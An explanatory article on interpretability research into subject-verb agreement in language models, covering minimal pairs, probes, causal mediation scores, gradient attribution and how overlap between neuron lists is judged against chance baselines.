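# Shared neurons for subject-verb agreement across sentence structures, and randomly initialised networks as a baseline

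## What would it mean for a language model to have an abstract representation of agreement?

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches its subject in number, as in the English "the key is" and "the keys are". This holds even when another noun is closer to the verb. In "the key to the cabinets is", the verb is singular to match "key", although the plural "cabinets" comes right before it. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor because it sometimes leads people to write "the key to the cabinets are".

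Large language models mostly get subject-verb agreement right. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes it only as a control, because current models already handle it well. How they do it is less clear. A model that continues "the key to the cabinets" with "is" may be applying the same rule it applies after "the key", "the key usually" and "the key that the guards carry". Or it may have learned a separate, unrelated habit for each sentence pattern that usually gives the right answer. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ask whether applying a particular rule consistently engages the same subset of the model. Researchers have tried since 2019 to find the individual components that matter for agreement, and since 2021 to count how many of them recur across sentence patterns.

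### From text to verb

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, until it assigns high probability to the words that follow in a large body of text. The text has no labels showing which words are subjects or which nouns are plural. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that preceded today's transformers, reached high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian after training only to predict the next word.

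A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations, and they change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron, or unit, is one position in the list. The model can favour "is" after "the key to the cabinets" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinets" only if its activations differ between the two inputs.

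Studies differ on which activations they count as neurons. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, count the coordinates of each layer's output. They worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), whose medium version has 24 layers of 1,024 neurons each. Kryvosheieva and colleagues use the same definition in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, instead count the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Their main model, pythia-1b, has 16 layers, each with 2,048 output coordinates and 8,192 activations inside the feed-forward block. It therefore has 32,768 neurons under the first definition and 131,072 under the second, so "the top 1% of neurons" refers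 to different activations, and a different number of them, depending on the definition.

### What minimal pairs can and cannot reveal

The standard test of agreement is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one element, of which only one is grammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give "the author laughs" and "the author laugh" as the simplest case. A tester can feed the model "the author" and check whether P(laughs) > P(laugh), that is, whether the model assigns the grammatical form the higher probability. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, and for sentences with two nouns they included every combination of singular and plural:

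- The farmer near the parent smiles.
- The farmer near the parents smiles.
- The farmers near the parent smile.
- The farmers near the parents smile.

A model that always chose the singular verb would get two of these four right, and so would a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun. To get all four right, a model has to track whether "farmer" is singular or plural.

Naturally occurring text is a much easier test, and a model can do well on it with very little grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM to predict a verb's number from the preceding words of Wikipedia sentences, and trained another that received only the common nouns among those words. The nouns-only network had almost no access to sentence structure, yet its error rate was just 4.2%, against 0.83% for the network that received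 all the words. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning a noun that differs in number from the subject, the nouns-only network's error rate rose to 46.4% across singular and plural subjects combined, which is close to chance.

Models rely on such shortcuts during training before they reach good scores. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) follows small models of 14 to 410 million weights through training. When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first gave the more frequent "is" the higher probability whatever the subject. Accuracy then rose sharply on plural subjects, except those followed by a singular attractor, and fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor, as one would expect if the models matched the verb to the preceding noun. All the conditions improved together only later. Michaelov and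 Arnett leave open whether this last stage reflects a general ability or sensitivity to ever longer word sequences.

The choice of verbs also affects test scores. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) report that minimal-pair tests overestimate how systematically models apply agreement. The models they examined scored up to 40% better on verbs that were likely in the context than a test over arbitrary verbs would suggest, so a good score can partly reflect familiar combinations of words.

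Better test sentences would remove some of these worries, but not the basic one that two different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Yao and colleagues observed this within a single model. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of their pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end of training, 141,000 steps later. Over that time, a third attention head took over from two others in carrying the subject's number to the verb's position, a change no one would have suspected from the accuracy figures.

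### The sentence structures

Testing whether agreement works the same way everywhere requires sentences that differ in structure but follow the same agreement rule. Finlayson and colleagues used six structures, and later experiments have reused most of them. The subject and its verb are in italics.

| Structure | Example | What separates subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The *athlete confuses* | Nothing |
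| Within a relative clause | The friend that the *lawyers like* | Nothing, but the attractor "friend" comes earlier |
| Across one adverb | The *kids* gently *admire* | One adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The *father* openly and deliberately *avoids* | Two adverbs and "and" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The *mother* behind the cars *approves* | A phrase with the attractor "cars" |
| Across a relative clause | The *farmer* that the parents love *confuses* | A clause with the attractor "parents" and a verb of its own |

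Finlayson and colleagues built 300 artificial sentence openings per structure from a fixed vocabulary, so that GPT-2 could not rely on word sequences common in its training text. Two adverbs joined by "and" put as many words between subject and verb as "behind the cars" does, but only the prepositional phrase adds a competing noun. The relative-clause example contains two agreement relations, since "love" has to match "parents" and "confuses" has to match "farmer", so a model that handles both must track the number of each subject separately. Some studies add a subject relative clause, as in Marvin and Linzen's "the officers that love the skater smile", where "officers" is the subject of both verbs.

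### One encoding, several, or a mixture

Yao and colleagues divide agreement into three steps: the model has to recognise and store the subject's number, move that information to the position where the verb is due, and raise the probability of the matching verb form there. Some of this processing must differ between structures. In "the athlete confuses", the subject comes immediately before the verb, whereas in "the farmer that the parents love confuses", it comes several words earlier, and "parents", the subject of "love", stands in between. An abstract representation requires the model to use the same encoding of the subject's number for agreement in every structure, even if other parts of the processing differ.

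Suppose a researcher lists, for each sentence structure, the neurons that matter most for choosing the verb form. If the model has a single abstract representation of agreement, the lists should be nearly identical. If it encodes agreement separately for each structure, the neurons that handle "the athlete confuses" would not matter in "the mother behind the cars approves", and two lists would overlap no more than two random ones. The model might also have some neurons that serve every structure and others that deal with what is peculiar to each. Some neurons would then appear on every list and others on only one, and similar structures should share more neurons than dissimilar ones.

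Linguists face the same choice between shared and separate processing in other parts of grammar. In both "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object has moved away from its verb, so many theories predict that the two constructions share some processing. But each also has its own quirks. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether language models process such constructions in a shared way.

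Whether shared neurons are evidence that a model has learned a rule depends on whether the same rule applies to the cases that share them. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied German articles, where "der" marks the masculine nominative but also the feminine dative and genitive. They learned changes to a model's weights that would switch the article in one combination of gender and case. These changes often affected articles in unrelated combinations too, and the neurons most affected by different changes overlapped substantially. Drechsel and colleagues concluded that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations, since a model following a strict rule would handle the combinations separately. In English, by contrast, the same agreement rule applies whether the subject is followed by an adverb or a relative clause, so a model that has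 learned the rule should share neurons across these structures.

### From probes to interventions

For some years, researchers usually used probes to look for grammatical information inside a network. In this method, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a researcher runs sentences through the model, records the activations and trains a separate classifier to predict some property from them. For agreement, the property could be whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about number.

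A successful probe can mislead in two ways, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). First, the model may not use the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that plays no part in later computation. Second, the probe may have learned the property itself, from surface patterns or by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this second problem, which measures how much better the probe does on the real task than on one with arbitrary labels that it can solve only by memorising. Belinkov adds that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, so a probe's score means little without a score from an untrained network for comparison.

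If every attempt to read a property from a model's activations with a probe fails, *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts this as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent. When probes succeed, the evidence is mixed on whether the model uses the information they find. Belinkov's review reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust an LSTM's activations, which improved its agreement on sentences designed to test it. But Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read well and found that the model's predictions did not always get much worse.

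*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied how BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a masked word instead of continuing a text, encodes number. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered number almost perfectly, which on its own would suggest a common encoding. But when Lasri and colleagues erased number information from the activations and measured the damage to agreement, they found that BERT relies on separate encodings for nouns and verbs. A probe can therefore suggest a common encoding when the model uses separate ones. BERT could still have an abstract representation in the sense used here, because both encodings could serve every sentence structure.

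An intervention avoids the problem by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's own output, with no added classifier to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues did this one neuron at a time. In the opening example, the researcher runs "the keys to the cabinets" through the model and records the value of one neuron. The researcher then runs "the key to the cabinets", setting only that neuron to the recorded value. If probability shifts from "is" towards "are", the neuron contributed to the choice of verb. If the probabilities stay the same, changing that neuron alone does not affect the verb, even if a probe can easily read number from it. Other experiments use ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or an average value to see what the model can no longer do.

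Once each neuron has such a score for each structure, we can compare structures by comparing their lists of scores. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) did this for a multilingual version of BERT in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They took the neurons that several structures shared as evidence for an abstract notion of agreement, separate from the individual structures, and the uneven extent of the sharing as a sign that specialised neurons exist too. This reading is the mixed hypothesis. To argue that the sharing was unlikely to be due to chance, they used a randomly initialised network as a baseline, with the same architecture but no training. Their reading rests on the inference that if the neurons that most affect agreement in one structure also most affect it in another, more often than chance would produce, then the model represents the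 subject's number abstractly.

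## How is one neuron's effect on agreement measured?

Which neurons count as high-effect depends on how researchers score them. Finlayson and colleagues based their score on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying how a treatment produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect is direct and how much comes through the mediator.

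*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to GPT-2. An edit to the text corresponds to the drug, a neuron to the aspirin, and the model's preference between two continuations to the patient's recovery. In the paper's worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22% and "he" 3% after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises "he" to 32% and lowers "she" to 2%. A longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), points out that a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the edit, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have fared without the drug.

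### The total effect

Finlayson and colleagues replaced the pronouns with two forms of a verb. Their basic quantity is the ratio

y = P(wrong form | prompt) / P(right form | prompt),

where the prompt is the beginning of a sentence up to the verb. If y is below 1, the model prefers the right form.

The edit, which they call swap-number, changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse and leaves everything else alone, including any attractor. "The key to the cabinets" becomes "the keys to the cabinets". The two verb forms keep their places in the fraction, so "are", the wrong form before the swap, is now the right one, and y should rise above 1. The total effect is the relative change in y:

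TE = (y after swap − y before) / y before = (y after swap / y before) − 1.

In an invented example, a model assigns "are" a quarter of the probability of "is" after "the key to the cabinets", so y = 0.25. It assigns "are" five times the probability of "is" after "the keys to the cabinets", so y = 5. The total effect is 5 / 0.25 − 1 = 19.

The 20-fold change in y is the product of two preferences for the right form, 4 to 1 with the singular subject and 5 to 1 with the plural. The total effect is therefore the same whichever subject the researcher starts from. But it can be large even if the model prefers the wrong form in one of the two sentences. A model that preferred "are" by 2 to 1 after "the key to the cabinets" and by 40 to 1 after "the keys to the cabinets" would also have a total effect of 19. So the total effect measures how strongly the model responds to the subject's number, not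 exactly how well it handles agreement. Finlayson and colleagues also reported the two preferences separately for this reason, and found that GPT-2 preferred the right form more strongly with plural subjects in every structure.

Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2's total effects, averaged over prompts and verbs, ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb came directly after the subject. To reach 1,000, a model has to assign the right form about 32 times the probability of the wrong one with both subjects. Phrases containing an attractor lowered the total effect. Adverbs raised it, and Finlayson and colleagues suspect this is because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which makes both forms more likely but especially the right one. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not have larger total effects, even though earlier work had found that larger models choose the right form more often.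 These results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which form is more likely, while the total effect depends on how much the ratio of their probabilities changes when the subject changes.

### The natural indirect effect

Giving a single neuron the value it takes on the swapped prompt also changes y, because the later layers compute their results from the new value. The natural indirect effect is the relative change:

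NIE = (y with the neuron changed / y before) − 1,

which Finlayson and colleagues averaged over all prompts and verbs. Suppose that changing one neuron in the invented example moves y from 0.25 to 0.35. Its NIE on this prompt is 0.35 / 0.25 − 1 = 0.4. The model still prefers "is", but by less than 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

A positive NIE means that the neuron's value for a plural subject pushes the model towards the plural verb, as it should. If changing the neuron instead lowered y to 0.2, its NIE would be −0.2, meaning that the plural value made the singular verb more likely. Mueller and colleagues interpret positive NIEs as a preference for correct verb forms and negative NIEs as a preference for incorrect ones.

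The effect is called "natural" because the neuron is set to a value it has on another sentence, whereas ablation with zero may give it a value it never takes on ordinary text. The overall state is still artificial, because one neuron has its value for a plural subject while the others at that point have their values for a singular one. If several neurons carry the same information, changing one may make little difference, so each may have a low NIE even though the model depends on them as a group.

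The counterpart to the NIE in mediation analysis is the natural direct effect. To measure it, the researcher swaps the word in the prompt but holds the neuron at its original value. For gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised them because a transformer's computations are nonlinear, so the effects need not add up.

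Mueller and colleagues measured the combined effect of neurons on agreement by ranking all the neurons by NIE and changing more and more of them together, starting from the top. They added neurons in batches of 96 for BERT and 128 for GPT-2 and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. Changing every neuron put the model in the state that the swapped prompt would have produced, so the combined effect then equalled the total effect. On simple agreement in English, XGLM reached its total effect with the top 4.5% of neurons. The combined effect kept growing until they had changed 16.5%, and changing the rest brought it back down to the total effect.

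Multilingual BERT showed this more strongly. Its combined effect on simple agreement peaked at about 340, yet its total effect was close to zero. Mueller and colleagues attribute the difference to many neurons with small negative NIEs, which may have other functions, such as tracking common word combinations. A model can therefore have only a weak overall preference for correct agreement even when some of its neurons strongly favour it. A list of the neurons with the highest NIEs includes only neurons that favour correct agreement.

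### How a few prompts can decide the ranking

Vig and colleagues divided by the original ratio because y varies a lot between prompts. This puts the prompts on a common scale, but it also produces very large numbers when the original ratio is tiny. If a neuron moves y from 0.001 to 0.051, its NIE is 50, although the model still gives the right verb about 20 times the probability of the wrong one. If it moves y from 0.5 to 2.5, the wrong verb becomes more likely than the right one, but the NIE is only 4.

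Such values can dominate an average. A neuron with an NIE of 0.1 on nine prompts and 50 on a tenth would average (9 × 0.1 + 50) / 10 = 5.09. It would rank above a neuron with an NIE of 5 on every prompt, even though the second neuron's effect is fifty times as large on nine of the ten prompts. Even with Finlayson and colleagues' 300 prompts per structure, a single NIE of 300 adds 1 to a neuron's average.

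The scale is also lopsided, because y is always positive, so an NIE can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit. A neuron that doubles y on one prompt and halves it on another has NIEs of 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25 even though the two changes cancel out proportionally. Averaging the logarithm of the factor by which y changes avoids both problems. On that measure, the neuron with nine NIEs of 0.1 and one of 50 multiplies y by about 1.6 on average, and the neuron with ten NIEs of 5 multiplies it by 6, so the second neuron now ranks higher.

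This matters for overlap because a few nouns and verbs might determine which neurons rank highest. Words that produce extreme ratios in two structures could put the same neurons on both lists and make the structures look more alike than they are. If the extreme ratios come from different words in each structure, they could hide neurons that the structures share. We can't tell from an average NIE whether either has happened. I would trust a ranking more if it stayed similar when calculated with medians or logarithms.

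### Which activations, and at which word

Like Finlayson and colleagues, Vig and colleagues count each coordinate of a word's representation in a layer as a neuron, which gives 768 to 1,600 neurons per layer depending on the size of GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in BERT, which has 12 layers of width 768, and 25,600 in XGLM, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. These totals equal 13 × 768 and 25 × 1,024, so each includes one more set of coordinates than the model has layers. The extra set presumably comes from the embeddings, the representations that enter the first layer.

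These totals rule out the activations inside the feed-forward block, which is four times as wide in BERT and would give 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. The researchers could still have changed either the feed-forward block's output or the whole layer's output, since both have the same width, and neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues specify which they used. The layer's output is a running total that includes what earlier layers contributed to the same coordinate, while the feed-forward block's output contains only what that block adds. Replacing one coordinate of the layer's output therefore transfers more information about the swapped subject than replacing one coordinate of the block's output.

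Kryvosheieva and colleagues use the outputs of all layers, but not the embeddings, in their main analysis. Their smallest model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each. This gives 76,800 units, so the top 1% is 768 units. Yao and colleagues instead record activations inside the feed-forward block, just after its nonlinear function. Each of these activations can affect many coordinates of the layer's output, so these neurons do not correspond one-to-one with those in the other studies.

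A neuron also has a separate activation at every word. Vig and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the profession, such as "nurse". Finlayson and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues do not state the position in their papers on agreement. In "the athlete confuses", the subject is also the last word before the verb, so for GPT-2 the two positions are the same. In "the mother behind the cars approves", the choice makes a big difference, because GPT-2 predicts the verb at "cars". A change to the last layer's output at "mother" cannot affect that prediction, because there are no attention heads left to carry it to "cars". Where the high-effect neurons seem to lie in the network may therefore depend on the position the researcher chose.

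### Scoring neurons by their activity

Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected neurons without changing anything in the model. They borrowed the approach from neuroscience, where researchers find brain regions involved in, say, recognising faces by comparing the response to faces with the response to other objects. Their materials were minimal pairs of complete sentences. For each sentence they recorded every unit's activation at the last token and took its absolute value. They then compared the grammatical sentences with the ungrammatical ones using Welch's t-test, whose statistic is

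t = (mean for grammatical − mean for ungrammatical) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of sentences. The units with the highest t made the list.

A small, consistent difference can produce a higher t than a large, variable one. With 1,000 sentences in each group, a unit whose average magnitude differs by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a t of about 4.5. A unit whose average differs by 1, with a standard deviation of 10, has a t of about 2.2. A single odd sentence is therefore less likely to put a unit on the list than if units were chosen by average NIE. But taking absolute values discards the sign, so a unit that is at +3 for every grammatical sentence and −3 for every ungrammatical one would show no difference.

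The t-statistic is correlational, so it may pick up differences that the model does not use, as a successful probe can. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who describe their analyses as primarily correlational, used ablation as a causal check. They selected units on 500 pairs, set these units to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on 500 other pairs, with randomly chosen units for comparison. If accuracy falls more than it does with random units, some of the selected units matter for the task. But ablation tests the selected units as a set, and many of them may contribute nothing.

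### Estimating effects from gradients

Measuring NIEs directly takes a lot of compute because, as Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching*, replacing activations one by one requires a separate run of the model for each replacement. With 25,600 neurons and 300 prompts, that is 7.68 million runs for one sentence structure. Yao and colleagues instead used Relevance Patching (RelP), which estimates every neuron's contribution from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if a neuron's activation increased slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the neurons. RelP scored all the feed-forward neurons of pythia-1b at one word position, on 400 examples, in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor.

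Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference as

m = log [P(right form | prompt) / P(wrong form | prompt)],

which is the negative logarithm of y. In the invented example, where y = 0.25, m is log 4, or about 1.39. A neuron's RelP score is the average over prompts of

activation × gradient of m with respect to that activation.

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.15, its score on that prompt is 0.3. RelP estimates that setting the neuron to zero would lower m from 1.39 to 1.09, making the right form about three times as likely as the wrong one instead of four times. A positive score means the neuron supports the right form.

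The estimate would be exact only if the model were linear. To get more reliable gradients, RelP treats the network as linear around each prompt by holding the nonlinear parts fixed at their values from the forward pass. The score is still an approximation, but it is closer to a causal measure than a t-statistic is, because it comes from the model's computation. Yao and colleagues used it only to propose candidate neurons, which they then tested with interventions.

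They judged sets of neurons by necessity and sufficiency. A set is necessary to the extent that the model's preference for the right form disappears when the neurons are set to their average values. It is sufficient to the extent that giving the neurons their values from the swapped prompt has the same effect as swapping the subject. In the invented example, swapping the subject moves m from 1.39 to −1.61, so a set that moved m halfway, to about −0.11, would be 50% sufficient. On the NIE scale, the same halfway change takes y from 0.25 to about 1.12, an NIE of roughly 3.5, which is 18% of the total effect of 19. How much of agreement a set of neurons seems to explain can therefore depend heavily on whether the effect is measured with ratios or logarithms.

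### Why the lists need not match

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Position in the sentence | Score | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues | Coordinate of a vector as wide as a layer's output | Not stated in the papers | Average NIE | Causal, for each neuron |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Coordinate of a layer's output | Last token of a complete sentence | Welch's t | Correlational, with a causal test of the selected set |
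| Yao and colleagues | Activation inside the feed-forward block | Separate scores at the subject, the preposition and the last word before the verb | RelP | Gradient estimate, with a causal test of the selected set |

Even if all these researchers had studied the same activations in the same model, their lists could differ. A neuron that is active whenever the subject is plural could have a high NIE, because changing it makes the model behave as if the subject's number had changed. But it would be equally active in "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", so comparing these two sentences would give it a t close to zero. A neuron that becomes active only after a verb that disagrees with its subject could show a large difference between the two sentences but play no part in choosing the verb, because the model has already made its prediction by then.

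RelP and the NIE can also give different results. RelP compares a neuron's activation with zero, while the NIE compares it with the neuron's value for the swapped subject. If a neuron is equally active after "the key" and "the keys" and always promotes "is", its NIE is zero because swapping the subject doesn't change its activation. Its RelP score is positive after "the key" and negative after "the keys", so the scores cancel out only when averaged over both kinds of subject.

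Yao and colleagues checked how much such choices matter in the final version of pythia-1b. When they multiplied the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two values instead of by its activation, the top 50 neurons stayed in exactly the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same. Their usual score leaves out any effect a neuron has through later feed-forward blocks. Including those effects made much more difference: 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024.

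## How is overlap measured, and how much would chance produce?

To measure overlap, a researcher scores every neuron separately for each sentence structure, keeps the k neurons with the highest scores in each, counts the neurons that appear on both lists, and divides by k:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two lists and |A ∩ B| is the number of neurons on both. If 12 of the top 30 neurons for "the athlete confuses" are also among the top 30 for "the mother behind the cars approves", the overlap is 12/30, or 40%. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) uses the same formula to compare languages instead of structures, and reports that any two languages share about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept.

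Other studies report intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which divides the shared neurons by all the neurons on either list. Two lists of k neurons with an overlap of s contain 2k − sk different neurons between them, so

IoU = sk / (2k − sk) = s / (2 − s).

An overlap of 40% is therefore an IoU of 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, and the one-sixth overlap in the comparison of languages is an IoU of 1/11, or about 0.09. The reverse conversion is s = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

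### The overlap of two random lists

Suppose a model has N neurons, and lists A and B each contain k of them drawn at random. Each neuron on list A then has a k/N probability of also being on list B, so the expected number on both lists is k × k/N = k²/N. Dividing by k gives a chance overlap of k/N, which is the fraction of neurons the researcher selects for each list.

The probability of sharing exactly r neurons follows the hypergeometric distribution:

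P(r) = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The numerator counts the versions of list B that contain r neurons from A and k − r from the rest of the model, and the denominator counts all possible versions of B. Adding up P(r) from the observed number upwards gives the probability that chance alone would produce at least that much overlap.

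Mueller and colleagues took the top 30 of multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons. Two random lists of this size share 900/9,984 = 0.09 neurons on average, an overlap of 0.3%. They share at least one neuron with a probability of about 0.086, and three or more with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Finlayson and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons in each layer. A layer of GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 neurons, so each list contains 51. Two random lists of that size share about 2.5 neurons on average, or 5% of each list, and they share at least five about one time in ten.

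Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the top 1% of all units, so the chance overlap is 1% for every model they studied. In GPT-2 XL, that is about 7.7 of the 768 selected units.

| Selection | Shared by chance | Chance overlap | An observed overlap of 10% would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 of 9,984 neurons | 0.09 | 0.3% | 33 times chance |
| Top 51 of 1,024 neurons in one layer | 2.5 | 5% | Twice chance |
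| Top 768 of 76,800 units | 7.7 | 1% | 10 times chance |

So an overlap of 10% would be strong evidence against chance in multilingual BERT, but weak evidence in a single layer of GPT-2 Medium.

The chance level also has to be on the same scale as the overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues give chance as 0.01%, the share of all the model's units expected to be on both lists if each were a random 1%. But they report their measured overlaps as shares of the selected 1%, and on that scale chance is 1%. Comparing the printed figures would overstate the ratio of overlap to chance a hundredfold.

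One way to put studies with different cut-offs on a common scale is the consistency index. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses it to check whether a medical model keeps selecting the same predictors when the patient sample changes. With s for the overlap and c = k/N for the chance overlap, it simplifies to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical lists. The correction matters most when the lists take up a large part of the model. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the top 100 of 768 neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT. Grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 of them, but two random lists would already share 13. The index is 0.66.

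### Why unrelated lists can share neurons

The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to make a list and that the two lists are independent. Neither assumption holds in a real model, and the resulting error can be very large. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, studied models that accept both sound and text. For each label, such as "dog", they found the neurons most specific to it in audio recordings and those most specific to it in written descriptions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, with lists of 200 neurons, the two lists for the same animal had an average IoU of 0.245, against 0.000185 for random lists. But lists for different animals, such as the sound of a dog and a description of a cat, had an IoU of 0.093, still about 500 times the random level.

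Lin and colleagues ran the hypergeometric test, and the largest p-value for matching labels across all their models and tasks was below 10⁻²⁹. The overlap between different animals would easily have passed too. Matching labels shared 2.6 times as much as mismatched ones, which is more informative. The team tested this difference by reassigning the text labels to the audio labels in every possible way and checking how often the gap was at least as large as the real one.

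For agreement, the equivalent of a mismatched label is a task with similar sentences that does not depend on the subject's number. Mueller and colleagues included two such tasks, one based on common word pairs such as "police officer" and the other on typical descriptions such as "red apple". If the neuron lists for agreement overlapped with the lists for these tasks as much as with each other, the overlap would have little to do with agreement. A randomly initialised network gives a different empirical estimate of chance overlap.

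Unrelated lists overlap partly because some neurons have extreme activations whatever the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occurred in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values stayed largely constant across inputs. Newer models still have them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive and trace them to a single controlling channel at a fixed position in each model.

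All the scores used for agreement depend on some difference or gradient, so a constant activation does not by itself put a neuron on a list of top-scoring neurons. But if a score is just the difference between two average activations, a neuron with a value near 1,000 needs to vary by only 0.1% to change by 1, which may be more than most neurons change in total. Such a neuron could rank near the top for every structure and for unrelated tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Welch's t does, largely removes this advantage.

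Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the same outlier units would be selected even when the labels were random. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and selected units on two separate halves of this data. If the same outliers had been selected each time, the overlap would have been high. It was 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% that the formula predicts.

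Effects can also concentrate in certain layers. If all the high-effect units of GPT-2 XL were in the last 12 of its 48 layers, the lists would in practice come from 19,200 units instead of 76,800, and chance overlap would be 4% instead of 1%. The error can go the other way if two structures have their strongest effects in different layers, since the lists would then share fewer neurons than the formula predicts. A better baseline keeps the number of neurons that each list has in each layer and draws them at random within the layer. The expected number of shared neurons is then

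Σ (a × b / n),

where a and b are the numbers of neurons that the two lists have in a layer, n is the size of that layer, and the sum runs over all layers. Lin and colleagues matched random neurons by layer in this way for one of their interventions, because up to 73% of their shared neurons for an emotion were in the last quarter of the layers. The shared neurons' advantage over the random ones hardly changed.

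The third problem is shared vocabulary. If "farmer" and "approves" appear in the prompts for both structures, a neuron that responds strongly to those words may appear on both lists, even if it has no effect with other nouns and verbs. Researchers can test this by using half of the vocabulary for the first structure and the other half for the second. Lin and colleagues similarly replaced the emotion words in their descriptions with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry". The new lists of shared neurons had an IoU of 0.52 to 0.53 with the old ones, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for different emotions, so most of the neurons did not depend on a particular word.

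### Choices that change the overlap

Selecting the top 5% of neurons in every layer finds those that matter most within each layer, but it includes layers where no neuron has much effect, and the lists for those layers may be mostly noise. Selecting from the whole model avoids this and finds the neurons that matter most in the model, but one or two layers with large effects can fill the list.

Chance overlap rises in proportion to the cut-off, the number of neurons selected for each list, and reaches 100% when the lists include the whole model. If the lists are very short, a single neuron changes the overlap a lot, by 3.3 percentage points in a list of 30. The most important factor is how the cut-off compares with the number of neurons that contribute to agreement, which nobody knows in advance.

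Measured overlap can be low even when the model uses exactly the same neurons in both structures. Suppose the same 100 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and no others, handle agreement in both. Each list of 768 would contain those 100 plus 668 selected by noise, and the overlap would be only about 14%. If 5,000 neurons contributed equally in both structures, noise would determine which 768 of them made each list, and the overlap would be about 15%. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs helps to detect this problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated theirs with the top 0.5% and the top 5% of units, for which chance overlap is 0.5% and 5%, and found similar patterns across grammatical categories.

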